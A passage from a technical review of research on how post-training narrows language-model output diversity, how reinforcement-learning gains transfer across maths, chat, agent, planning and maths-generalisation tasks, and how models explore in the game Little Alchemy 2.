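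The later epochs mostly trained the model on problems it could already solve. The share of training weight on problems it solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%. Chen and colleagues argue that once a model has solved a problem even once in eight attempts, more training on it doesn't help if the goal is to solve more problems. A model with a true success rate of 1/8 is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can only make its answers more alike. They overstate this a little, since a model with a true success rate of 1% will sometimes get one answer in eight right by luck, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is 92%.

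Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised the 256-attempt score above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The ordinary training run also made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but a larger number that the base model could solve became unsolvable. A model can therefore learn something new even while its score over many attempts falls.

### Where models lose diversity

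If reward were the main cause, most of the loss of diversity should occur during reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy from each training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories, and used Sentence-BERT to measure how much the answers varied in meaning.

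They followed two versions with 7 billion parameters: Think, built to reason at length before answering, and Instruct, built to answer directly. Both went through SFT, then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

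| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Imitation caused most of the loss of diversity. Think's SFT data was about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models, so the answers in it had little variety. Instruct started from Think's SFT model and then trained on a broader mixture, which restored some of the lost diversity. Instruct's −38 is the net result of both steps. The versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

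The reinforcement learning stage for Think and Instruct had no KL penalty, so its optimum should have been extremely narrow. But the average change in diversity was small and, for Think, slightly positive, which is hard to explain with a purely mathematical account of collapse. These were finite runs, though, and Think had little diversity left to lose.

In this model family, the averages also hide a large effect on a task close to the rewarded ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity to reinforcement learning. On stories, for which there was no suitable reward, the models trained only by reinforcement learning stayed about as varied as the base model and won about half of their comparisons with it.

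SFT doesn't always narrow a model either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be less or more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct both problems. This supports the view that Think's narrow data was responsible, although Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models and didn't vary the data.

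To test whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing, they made the Think models skip it. This cut accuracy on GSM8K by 18% but didn't make the answers more varied. Stories became slightly more diverse, but not nearly enough to make up for the diversity lost. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights.

Another part of the format, the chat template, may matter more. This is the set of fixed markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yun and colleagues that found these templates themselves reduce diversity. Skipping the reasoning leaves the template in place, so the experiment with Think can't measure how much of the lost diversity comes from the template.

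### Losing the ability to switch

A model that gives the same answer every time could still be useful if it gave a different one when asked. For example, someone who dislikes "The Daily Loaf" can ask for something less traditional. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether narrow training also weakens this ability to adjust.

Researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then asked the models new questions, first with no guidance and then with an instruction to answer from a particular side.

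With no guidance, the models soon chose the trained side almost every time, as intended. But they also became worse at following an instruction to take the other side, even on topics left out of the training. Longer training and a weaker KL penalty both made this worse. The effect took longer to appear when models answered in their own words, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

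When asked which answer matched the opposing value, the models often couldn't tell, so they were mostly not refusing. A little extra training on that question alone restored much of the lost ability, and the models still mostly favoured the trained side by default.

The formula for the optimum can't explain this, because it applies to one prompt at a time. An instruction to take the other side makes a different prompt, and the training never rewarded a model for ignoring that instruction. The damage must have spread through the weights that all prompts share. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training, which is much cruder than the training developers use for released models, so the size of the effect may be different in those models. The risk still matters for open-ended work, where people often find out what they want by rejecting the first suggestion.

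### Diversity among good answers

All these measures can give a high score to a model whose outputs are poor, because sixteen incoherent stories may be very different from one another. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only variety among answers of adequate quality, which it calls effective semantic diversity.

Researchers removed the goals from 108 competitive programming problems. The model received a description of some input, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, and could write any function that did something with it. It wrote 32 programs for each problem. A program counted as adequate if it ran without errors and returned something, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test. For 100 story prompts, another language model judged the stories' quality and similarity.

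Models trained on preferences, by DPO or reinforcement learning, had more effective diversity than SFT or base models on both tasks because many more of their programs ran. Among the programs that ran, however, they produced more duplicates than SFT models did.

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. Eight of the base model's programs run, and all 8 do different things, while 28 of the tuned model's programs run and do 14 different things. The tuned model gives the user more to choose from, although half of its working programs are repeats. With thousands of attempts and an automatic way to discard failures, the base model might offer more variety. Shypula and colleagues' result is therefore strongest when attempts are limited or someone has to read them all. Running without errors is also a low standard, since a program can meet it without doing anything interesting.

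Karouzos and colleagues found that the share of lost diversity that comes from having fewer wrong answers depends on the task. On a set of basic programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when they looked at correct answers alone, so most of it came from having fewer wrong answers. On instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the loss remained, so the tuned models' correct answers had also become less varied.

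### Getting variety back

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. A narrowed model nearly always answers California when asked to name a US state, but when asked for a distribution over states, it gives one much closer to how often each state appears in ordinary text. In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those the model gave when asked for one at a time, and it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

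Asking for probabilities may not help much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o generated 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. A smaller Llama model did very slightly better with probabilities. A list probably helps because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. Either way, the weights must still hold much of the variety that is lost when the model is repeatedly asked for a single answer.

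GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward, so that the optimum itself is varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of answers and score them as usual.
2. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
3. Among the good answers, find the one that the starting model was most likely to give. This is the anchor.
4. Give every good answer the anchor's reward, plus a bonus that is larger the less likely the starting model was to give it. Leave the other rewards alone.

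The bonus is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{anchor})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which exactly cancels the starting model's preference. Suppose the threshold for bakery names is 1.0 and beta is 0.1. All three names meet the threshold, "The Daily Loaf" is the anchor, and the new rewards are 1.00, 1.05 and 1.09. The optimum now gives each name a probability of one third. "Second Rise" loses the advantage of its higher score because the method treats all names that meet the threshold as equally good. A developer who wants the best name would set the threshold at 1.2, and MARA would then change nothing.

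On the task of producing 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. Results on creative questions were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train a small chat model with MARA and with GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm that trained R1-Zero. The better version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per question, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. It also scored higher on a second reward model not used in training. But the uncertainty on each count is about 0.25, so chance could explain some of the gap. Diversity of meaning was also the same as under GRPO and lower than before training.

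A more direct approach rewards answers for being both good and different. In a simple version, the trainer samples several answers and multiplies each one's quality score by the share of the others that differ from it in meaning. Suppose three of four stories are about a lighthouse keeper and score 0.8 for quality, while the fourth is about a beekeeper and scores 0.7. Each lighthouse story differs from only one of the other three, so its reward falls to about 0.27. The beekeeper story differs from all three and keeps its 0.7. Training then favours beekeeper stories until they become common enough to lose this advantage.

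A policy can exploit this reward by switching language or going off topic, since both make an answer different. *Forty Shades of Blue*, a 2026 follow-up to this work, counts diversity only when an answer passes a quality threshold. The threshold for each prompt depends on how well a frozen reference model does. The method, MODA, also puts a numbered marker in the prompt and trains one policy to behave differently for each number, so a user could ask for mode 1, then mode 2. The paper reports higher Sentence-BERT diversity without a loss of quality, in tests that include scientific ideas and creative writing.

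### When narrowing hurts an open-ended task

Narrowing does little harm when a task has one right answer and the model usually finds it. For example, it doesn't matter if a model gives sixteen identical solutions to a school maths problem, as long as they are correct. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better maths results with reverse KL than with forward KL, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's outputs more varied than was useful.

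A narrowed model can also be the better choice for a task with many good answers if the user needs only one, such as a eulogy. On story prompts, the finished Olmo models had lost 63% of the base model's diversity of meaning, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

A user who asks for ten drafts to choose from is worse off if the model returns one draft in ten different wordings. Brainstorming and search also depend on variety.

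Narrowing can also do harm that no single user notices, because the loss of variety shows only across many users' outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

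## What carries over from rewarded tasks to other tasks

A model may have improved at tasks it wasn't rewarded for even if it gives similar answers every time. Training on maths has made some models better at conversation, and training on search questions has made an agent better at online shopping. Other gains disappear when the task changes. The most useful experiments train several copies of one model on different tasks, then test every copy on all of them.

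### Maths and conversation

Most comparisons of RLVR with RLHF change both the prompts and the reward, because maths prompts are scored by a verifier and chat prompts by a reward model. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, and trained each copy on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that makes an answer more likely if it scores better than a second network predicted.

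The maths prompts were competition problems. The web prompts were questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, each with a reference answer. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward model scored the whole reply without a reference answer.

The table gives scores in per cent. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each reply with one from a version of GPT-4.

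| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The chat-trained model almost matched the maths-trained model on MATH500, scoring 0.6 points lower (three problems out of 500), although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The gap was wider on AIME, where the chat-trained model scored 11.7%, the maths-trained model 14.3% and the base model 7.7%.

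Models trained on maths did far worse at conversation than models trained on chat, and training on more questions with checkable answers doesn't seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model whose developers used the web verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.4 points when training used maths prompts and by 12.7 points when it used web prompts. The feature-coverage condition from RLHF theory suggests why the gain depended so much on the prompts. A model can learn tact from a reward model only if the scored answers differ in tact, and two correct solutions to a probability problem barely differ in that respect.

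The two abilities also needed different amounts of training. With 1,000 chat prompts, the MATH500 score had already risen to 76.4%, while the AlpacaEval 2 score was 34.8%. The AlpacaEval 2 score then rose to 46.4% with 3,000 prompts and 61.2% with 5,000. The runs with more prompts also trained for more steps, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

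### How much of the gain is transfer

The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after maths training, but some of this improvement in conversation may come from learning to answer and then stop, which is useful but has little to do with mathematical reasoning. The base model could barely hold a conversation. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard replies ran on until they hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 3% after maths training.

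Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model that could already follow instructions. Maths training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Chat training raised these scores to 35.1% and 45.9%. Much of the Qwen model's gain therefore probably came from learning to give a finished reply. Llama also gained little on maths, from 43.6% to 46.8% on MATH500, so it had less improvement to carry over.

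The improvement in the other direction, from chat to maths, needs a different explanation. The base model could probably already do much of the maths, but unreliably. Given 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the base model solved 33.3% of them at least once, the chat-trained model 36.7% and the maths-trained model 38.9%. These figures are much closer together than the single-attempt scores. Tidier formatting can't account for the improvement, because format errors were rare to begin with, and the share of MATH500 problems that the model got wrong through bad reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training.

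*OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025), a summary of research on mathematical generalisation for Ai2, cites a result that fits this explanation. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning could raise the maths accuracy of Qwen models by more than 10 points even when the rewards were random or wrong. If a random reward can bring out ability a model already has, a reward for good conversation presumably can too, without teaching any mathematics.

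The reward model that trained the chat-trained model and the judge that graded it may favour the same qualities, so Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade three of the models again. Its scores were much lower. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model fell from 61.2% to 21.9% and the maths-trained model from 29.9% to 8.9%. The order stayed the same, but the chat-trained model's lead over the maths-trained model shrank from 31 points to 13. Length doesn't explain this lead, because AlpacaEval 2 corrects for it. However, both judges are language models, and no human graded the replies.

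*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found a similar gap on chat and creative writing. Models that reasoned before answering and learned from a reward model beat maths-trained reasoning models by 10 to 25 points on average. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the result supports the ranking but doesn't show what caused it.

The order of training matters too. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on maths, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, so rewards for correct answers can reduce some conversational ability. Training on maths first and chat second gave the best MATH500 score, 83.2%, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard scores were about 80% in both orders, so it is hard to say how much conversational ability the model lost.

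In SFT runs with 5,000 examples, training on chat conversations cut MATH500 from 71.6% to 46.2%, and training on maths solutions cut it to 65.8%. The chat examples also lowered AlpacaEval 2, to 2.6%. Both runs made the model worse at the kind of task it was imitating, so the examples may just have been unsuitable, and the results don't clearly favour reinforcement learning.

The main pattern held for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose AlpacaEval 2 score reached 35.6% after maths training and 63.6% after chat training. Every test used a single request and a single reply, so the results don't cover tasks in which a model has to act, read the outcome and act again.

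### From one agent environment to another

Two studies from 2026 trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which had already learned to follow instructions. They chose five environments:

- WebShop, where the agent finds and buys a product that fits a description
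- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine
- TextCraft, where it crafts items as in the game Minecraft
- ALFWorld, where it does household tasks through text commands
- BabyAI, where it moves through a simple grid world

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores. Each row is a copy of the model trained in one environment.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
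|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The agent gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained, but only 3.4 in the others. For the smaller model, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Agents transferred skills much better to harder tasks in the same environment. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

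The biggest gain in a new environment came when the agent trained on SearchQA was tested on WebShop, where the score rose by 18 points. Xi and colleagues compared transcripts to see why. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box and then got lost in the long results. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked them out of the page, a habit that carried over because both environments reward it.

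The worst loss came after training on BabyAI, when the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. That's plausible, but the smaller model had the same list in training, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Either the larger model learned a different habit from the same experience, or the list isn't the whole explanation.

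Some environments were also hard to transfer to. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command, which gives an agent little to learn from during a task. In one SearchQA transcript, the agent trained on ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search until it failed, while the agent trained on SearchQA made its searches more specific and recovered.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training a model in one environment usually lowered its scores in unseen ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), and repeated each run three times. The original model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, which would have left no room for a decline, so they prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop,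 and the other had an SFT warm-up on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Of the 18 scores they report for unseen environments, 16 were lower after training than before it.

Both studies include WebShop and ALFWorld, so their results for that pair can go side by side:

| Starting model | WebShop, before and after ALFWorld training | ALFWorld, before and after WebShop training |
|---|---|---|
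| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1, brief WebShop training | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1, SFT warm-up | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

Training on household tasks made the Qwen models better at shopping and the Llama models worse. The studies used different turn limits and training settings, so the model family may not be the cause. Forgetting also explains part of the Llama decline. The model whose score fell from 34.4 to 15.2 had just learned WebShop in 20 training steps and was then trained on something else for 150 steps. Forgetting can't explain the fall on ALFWorld, because this model had no special training there to forget.

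Whether training in one environment helps or harms an agent in another therefore depends on details that nobody has identified. In both studies, the effect on other environments was small compared with the agent's gain in the environment it trained in.

### Properties of the training that help

Liu and colleagues looked for what distinguishes the training environments that did the least harm to performance on other tasks, and settled on two properties. State information richness is the number of characters of text the agent has to read at each step. Planning complexity is the average number of steps a task takes, with every failure counted as 50 steps.

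| Training environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Rank on unseen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two best environments score fairly high on both properties, while WebShop tasks are short and ALFWorld descriptions are brief. Realism didn't seem to matter, since an abstract box puzzle did better than a simulated home. But with only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well. SciWorld and ALFWorld also differ by only 1.5 steps.

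Liu and colleagues tested whether the agent trained on ALFWorld ranked last on unseen environments because it had learned the most in training and so had changed the most. They trained an agent on Sokoban for twice as long. It then gained more on Sokoban than the ALFWorld agent had on ALFWorld, but it still ranked higher on unseen environments.

They also tested the amount of text directly by adding irrelevant details to the agent's observations. An ALFWorld agent might read that the wall is painted blue, or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. The goal, the actions and the reward stayed the same. Training with these distractions led to higher average success on unseen environments in all six comparisons. For example, the warmed-up model averaged 18.0% on ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld before any training on WebShop. Ordinary WebShop training lowered this to 13.3%, while training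 with distractions lowered it only to 17.7%.

The distractions therefore prevented most of the loss in that case, but they didn't add any ability. In all six comparisons, the agent still did worse on average in unseen environments than it had before reinforcement learning, so "improves generalisation" overstates the result.

Reasoning step by step before each action also seemed to help. The warmed-up agent trained on ALFWorld scored 30.5% on WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it. On ALFWorld itself, an agent can do well without reasoning, and the less-prepared starting model scored slightly higher without it (77% against 73%). Liu and colleagues suggest that agents that don't reason learn shortcuts that work in only one environment. However, they switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so the low WebShop score could come from what the agent learned or from being unable to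 reason during testing on an unfamiliar task.

The SFT warm-up reduced later score losses in environments that its data covered, but not in Sokoban, which the data left out. After training on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. After training on WebShop, the Sokoban score held steady without the warm-up (12.5% to 12.8%) and fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. Developers can't list every kind of open-ended task in advance, so a warm-up could easily hurt more tasks than it helps.

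Training in more environments is a more dependable remedy. When Xi and colleagues trained their WebShop agent on TextCraft as well, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training on all five environments, mixed together or one after another, also worked well overall. But each environment needs a simulator and a reward, which open-ended tasks lack.

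### Planning in unfamiliar domains

Agents may fail in a new environment because they don't know its commands or can't make sense of its messages. A planning test removes most of these difficulties by giving the model a full description of the rules. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino et al., 2026) uses a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL file lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one and what each one changes, along with a starting state and a goal. The model writes a list of actions, such as moving truck 1 from depot 1 to depot 2, and a program checks whether they are legal and reach the goal.

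Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains, including ferries, parking and stacking blocks. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid. It produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase, so its true success rate there is unlikely to be above about 0.6%.

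Reinforcement learning didn't change this. Belcamino and colleagues took a model after one pass of SFT and trained it further with GRPO. A plan earned 1 if it was legal and reached the goal, 0.1 if it was legal but fell short, and −0.1 if it broke a rule about when an action is allowed. This model reached 78.1% in the familiar domains and 0% in the unseen ones. The reward didn't favour copying the example plans, so imitation in the final stage can't be the only cause of the failure in unseen domains, though the model had first been trained to imitate those plans.

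The failed plans were well formed and seldom broke the rules, but they went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could write legal actions in a domain it had never seen, which is a kind of transfer, but it had not learned to choose the actions that led toward the goal.

Two further versions suggest that the skill depended closely on the form of the problems, not only on an understanding of them. Belcamino and colleagues replaced all meaningful names with codes such as "a_0", in both training and testing, and retrained the model with SFT. Average success in the familiar domains fell to 71.4%. Success in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to 0%, while block stacking rose from 90% to 100%. Another version removed time stamps and brackets from the plans but left the actions unchanged. Success on block stacking then fell to 4%, and reinforcement learning brought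 it back to 92%.

Belcamino and colleagues tested one very small model on two unseen domains, with one run of each version, and they limit their claims accordingly. Ten training domains may be too few for general planning to emerge. The paper also gives no score for the untrained model on Rover and Briefcase, so the 0% shows that training failed to create an ability in those domains but doesn't show that it destroyed one.

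### Harder problems and new methods in maths

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a maths problem can go beyond the training problems. It can be a harder version of the same problem, combine two familiar skills, or need a different method. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning alone, with 1,000 problems for each setting. They used programs to generate the problems from templates, so they controlled exactly what the model practised.

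Training carried over best to harder versions of the same problems. Dziri reports that after training on the two lowest levels of difficulty, the model improved by an average of 38 points at those levels and 19 points on somewhat harder problems. The gains varied widely by task. On logic puzzles, the model started at about 30% and gained 61 points at the trained levels and 53 on harder problems. In geometry, it started below 15% and gained 31 points at the trained levels and 8 on harder problems.

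The gains also didn't always carry over to harder problems. In one test, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. It scored 3% at level 5 both before and after training on levels 1 to 4. The method for finding the divisor doesn't change as the numbers grow, so a model that had learned it in general should have improved.

Combining skills was harder still. One example asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

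$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1), \qquad x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, the factor the polynomials share. The training covers factorising polynomials and finding common divisors of whole numbers, but never combines the two. Across seven such pairs of skills, training greatly improved the separate skills, but for almost every pair the model still couldn't reliably solve the combined problem.

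Training led to almost no improvement on problems that needed a new method. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts, and working through the cases is a good method. In the matching test problem, it counts the words of length $n$ that can be made from three different letters, with $n-1$ copies of each. Working through cases is impractical for a general $n$. The quick method is to count all $3^n$ strings and subtract the three that use one letter $n$ times, which gives $3^n - 3$. On most problems of this kind, the model scored close to zero both before and after training.

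The one exception is the most worrying result for open-ended work. Before reinforcement learning, the model did unusually well on problems about the rank of a matrix (the number of its linearly independent rows) when they needed an unusual method. Reinforcement learning on the ordinary versions undid this. Sun and colleagues think training reinforced the model's habitual method and discouraged it from trying others. This is a single case, but it fits the earlier finding that training makes rare correct answers rarer.

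These experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and a fairly small set of problems, so they don't show what a much larger model could learn from broader training. But a missing reward can't be the only reason learned strategies fail on new tasks, because every OMEGA problem and every planning problem has a checkable answer, and the models still failed once the task needed more than the practised procedure.

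### Skills a model lacks and skills it doesn't use

A model can fail on a new task because its skill doesn't work there, or because it has a suitable skill but doesn't recognize that the task calls for it. Both failures produce the same score, but a better prompt may be enough if the model already has the skill, while a model that lacks it needs more training or a different tool.

Naming the method in the prompt is the simplest way to tell whether a model can't carry it out or just doesn't use it unprompted. In the word-counting problem, a researcher could add "count all the strings, then subtract the ones that break the rule". If the score jumps, the model could already do the steps but didn't use them without the hint. If it stays near zero, the model probably can't carry out the method. Sampling many answers without a hint is a cruder test, but if the method turns up even once in 200 attempts,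 the model can at least produce it.

OMEGA comes closest to this among the studies of transfer. It tests the same model on the two separate skills and on the combined problem, so if the model fails the combined problem, the reason can't be that it never learned the skills. But OMEGA can't show whether the model failed to identify both skills as relevant or identified them and couldn't combine them. The results on the matrix problems are similarly ambiguous, because training may have removed the unusual method or left it intact but unused.

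In the planning study, the model probably recognised the task. The prompt stated the goal and the rules, and the model responded with mostly legal actions, but it lacked a way of choosing between them. However, the researchers took only the most likely plan for each problem, so a less likely plan could have been correct.

We can't tell the two failures apart from the scores in the agent studies, although the transcripts offer some clues. The agent trained on SearchQA clearly applied its searching skill in WebShop. An easy test for the agent trained on BabyAI would be to add a list of available actions to WebShop, but Xi and colleagues don't report one. If the score recovered, that would mean the agent could still shop and had only come to rely on the list. Liu and colleagues could similarly test an agent trained without reasoning by letting it reason.

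The experiments by Yin and colleagues measure how good the replies are, so they can't show whether a maths-trained model is unable to write a considerate reply or doesn't realise that the user wants one. Explicitly asking the model for a considerate reply would help settle this.

Dierking and colleagues tested recognition directly in their work on opposing values and found that failures of recognition explained at least part of their models' failure to switch sides. Such tests are harder to use on a truly open-ended task, because the researcher may not know which method works and so can't put it in a hint.

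## Exploring when nothing is scored

When nobody knows which method will work, an agent has to find one by trying things. *Exploration* means acting to learn something new, and *exploitation* means using what already works. A score makes exploration much easier. An agent that wants to speed up a program can try ten changes, time each one and keep the fastest. Without a timer, it still sees what each change does, but it must judge for itself which results are worth pursuing. An agent may also need to take many steps that achieve nothing on their own, such as reading a manual or opening every drawer. Training that rewards only finished tasks gives no direct credit for those steps.

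### Three ways to explore

Pan and colleagues studied exploration with Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time, such as water and fire to make steam. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, but only 3,452 pairs (about 1.3%) produce anything. They distinguish three ways to choose the next pair.

*Random exploration* leaves part of the choice to chance. In a language model, a setting called the sampling temperature controls how much. At 0, the model always picks its most probable next token, and higher settings make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

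*Uncertainty-driven exploration* favours elements that the player has seldom used. If $T$ is the number of attempts and $t_e$ is how often the player has chosen element $e$, the element's uncertainty score is

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

*Empowerment* favours actions that open up more options later. The empowerment of combining A and B is

$$E(A,B) = P(\text{A and B combine}) \times \sum_i P(\text{the result is } i)\, E(i)$$

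where $E(i)$ depends on the future combinations that element $i$ makes possible. Pan and colleagues took their starting values from a neural network that earlier researchers had used to model the game. They then raised an element's value when it helped make something new and lowered it slightly when a combination failed.

In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Suppose we use those counts as the empowerment values. If one pair has a 10% chance of making "human" and another has a 90% chance of making "alien", their empowerment is 8.3 and 0.9, so the first pair is the better choice.

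Suppose the player has both elements and has made 100 attempts, nine of them with "human" and none with "alien". The uncertainty scores are about 0.68 for "human" and 2.15 for "alien", so an uncertainty-driven player tries "alien" next, even though it can be used to make very few new elements. The player needs only a count of past attempts to calculate uncertainty, but has to know something about humans and aliens to estimate empowerment.

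### How models and people played

Pan and colleagues gave each of five models the rules, a list of the elements it had found and a record of earlier attempts. Each model made 500 attempts per game. The human results came from 29,493 players.

| Player | Average number of elements found |
|---|---|
| o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 177 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25 |
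| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9 |

The comparison with people probably favors the models. The players made about 159 attempts each on average, and 90% stopped before 500, so a typical person had fewer chances than the models to find something. GPT-4o therefore did worse relative to people than its 35 against their 42 suggests, and o1's lead is somewhat less impressive.

Pan and colleagues recorded which elements each player chose and which it passed over, then used a regression to estimate how strongly an element's uncertainty and empowerment scores predicted that choice. A weight of zero on empowerment would mean that, other things being equal, the player was no more likely to choose "human" than "alien". Most of the models had empowerment weights close to zero, far below people's, while o1's was higher than people's.

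Raising the temperature made the models repeat themselves less and improved their results a little. Most of their new combinations still produced nothing, because the extra randomness strengthened their preference for rarely used elements without increasing the influence of empowerment on their choices.

The game only partly tests exploration without a score. Players had to decide where to look, but the instructions set the goal of finding new elements, and the game showed after every attempt whether they had succeeded.

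Memory may also have helped, since fans have published Little Alchemy 2 recipes online and a large model might recall some of them. Recall could also raise the model's apparent weight on empowerment, because the model would often choose elements that it remembers from many recipes. A version of the game with invented elements and new recipes would separate recall from exploration.

The results count against the simple claim that reward training stops models from exploring. DeepSeek-R1 had extensive reward training and still found twice as many elements as the average person. But Pan and colleagues didn't test the DeepSeek base model, so we can't tell whether reward training helped or hurt its exploration.

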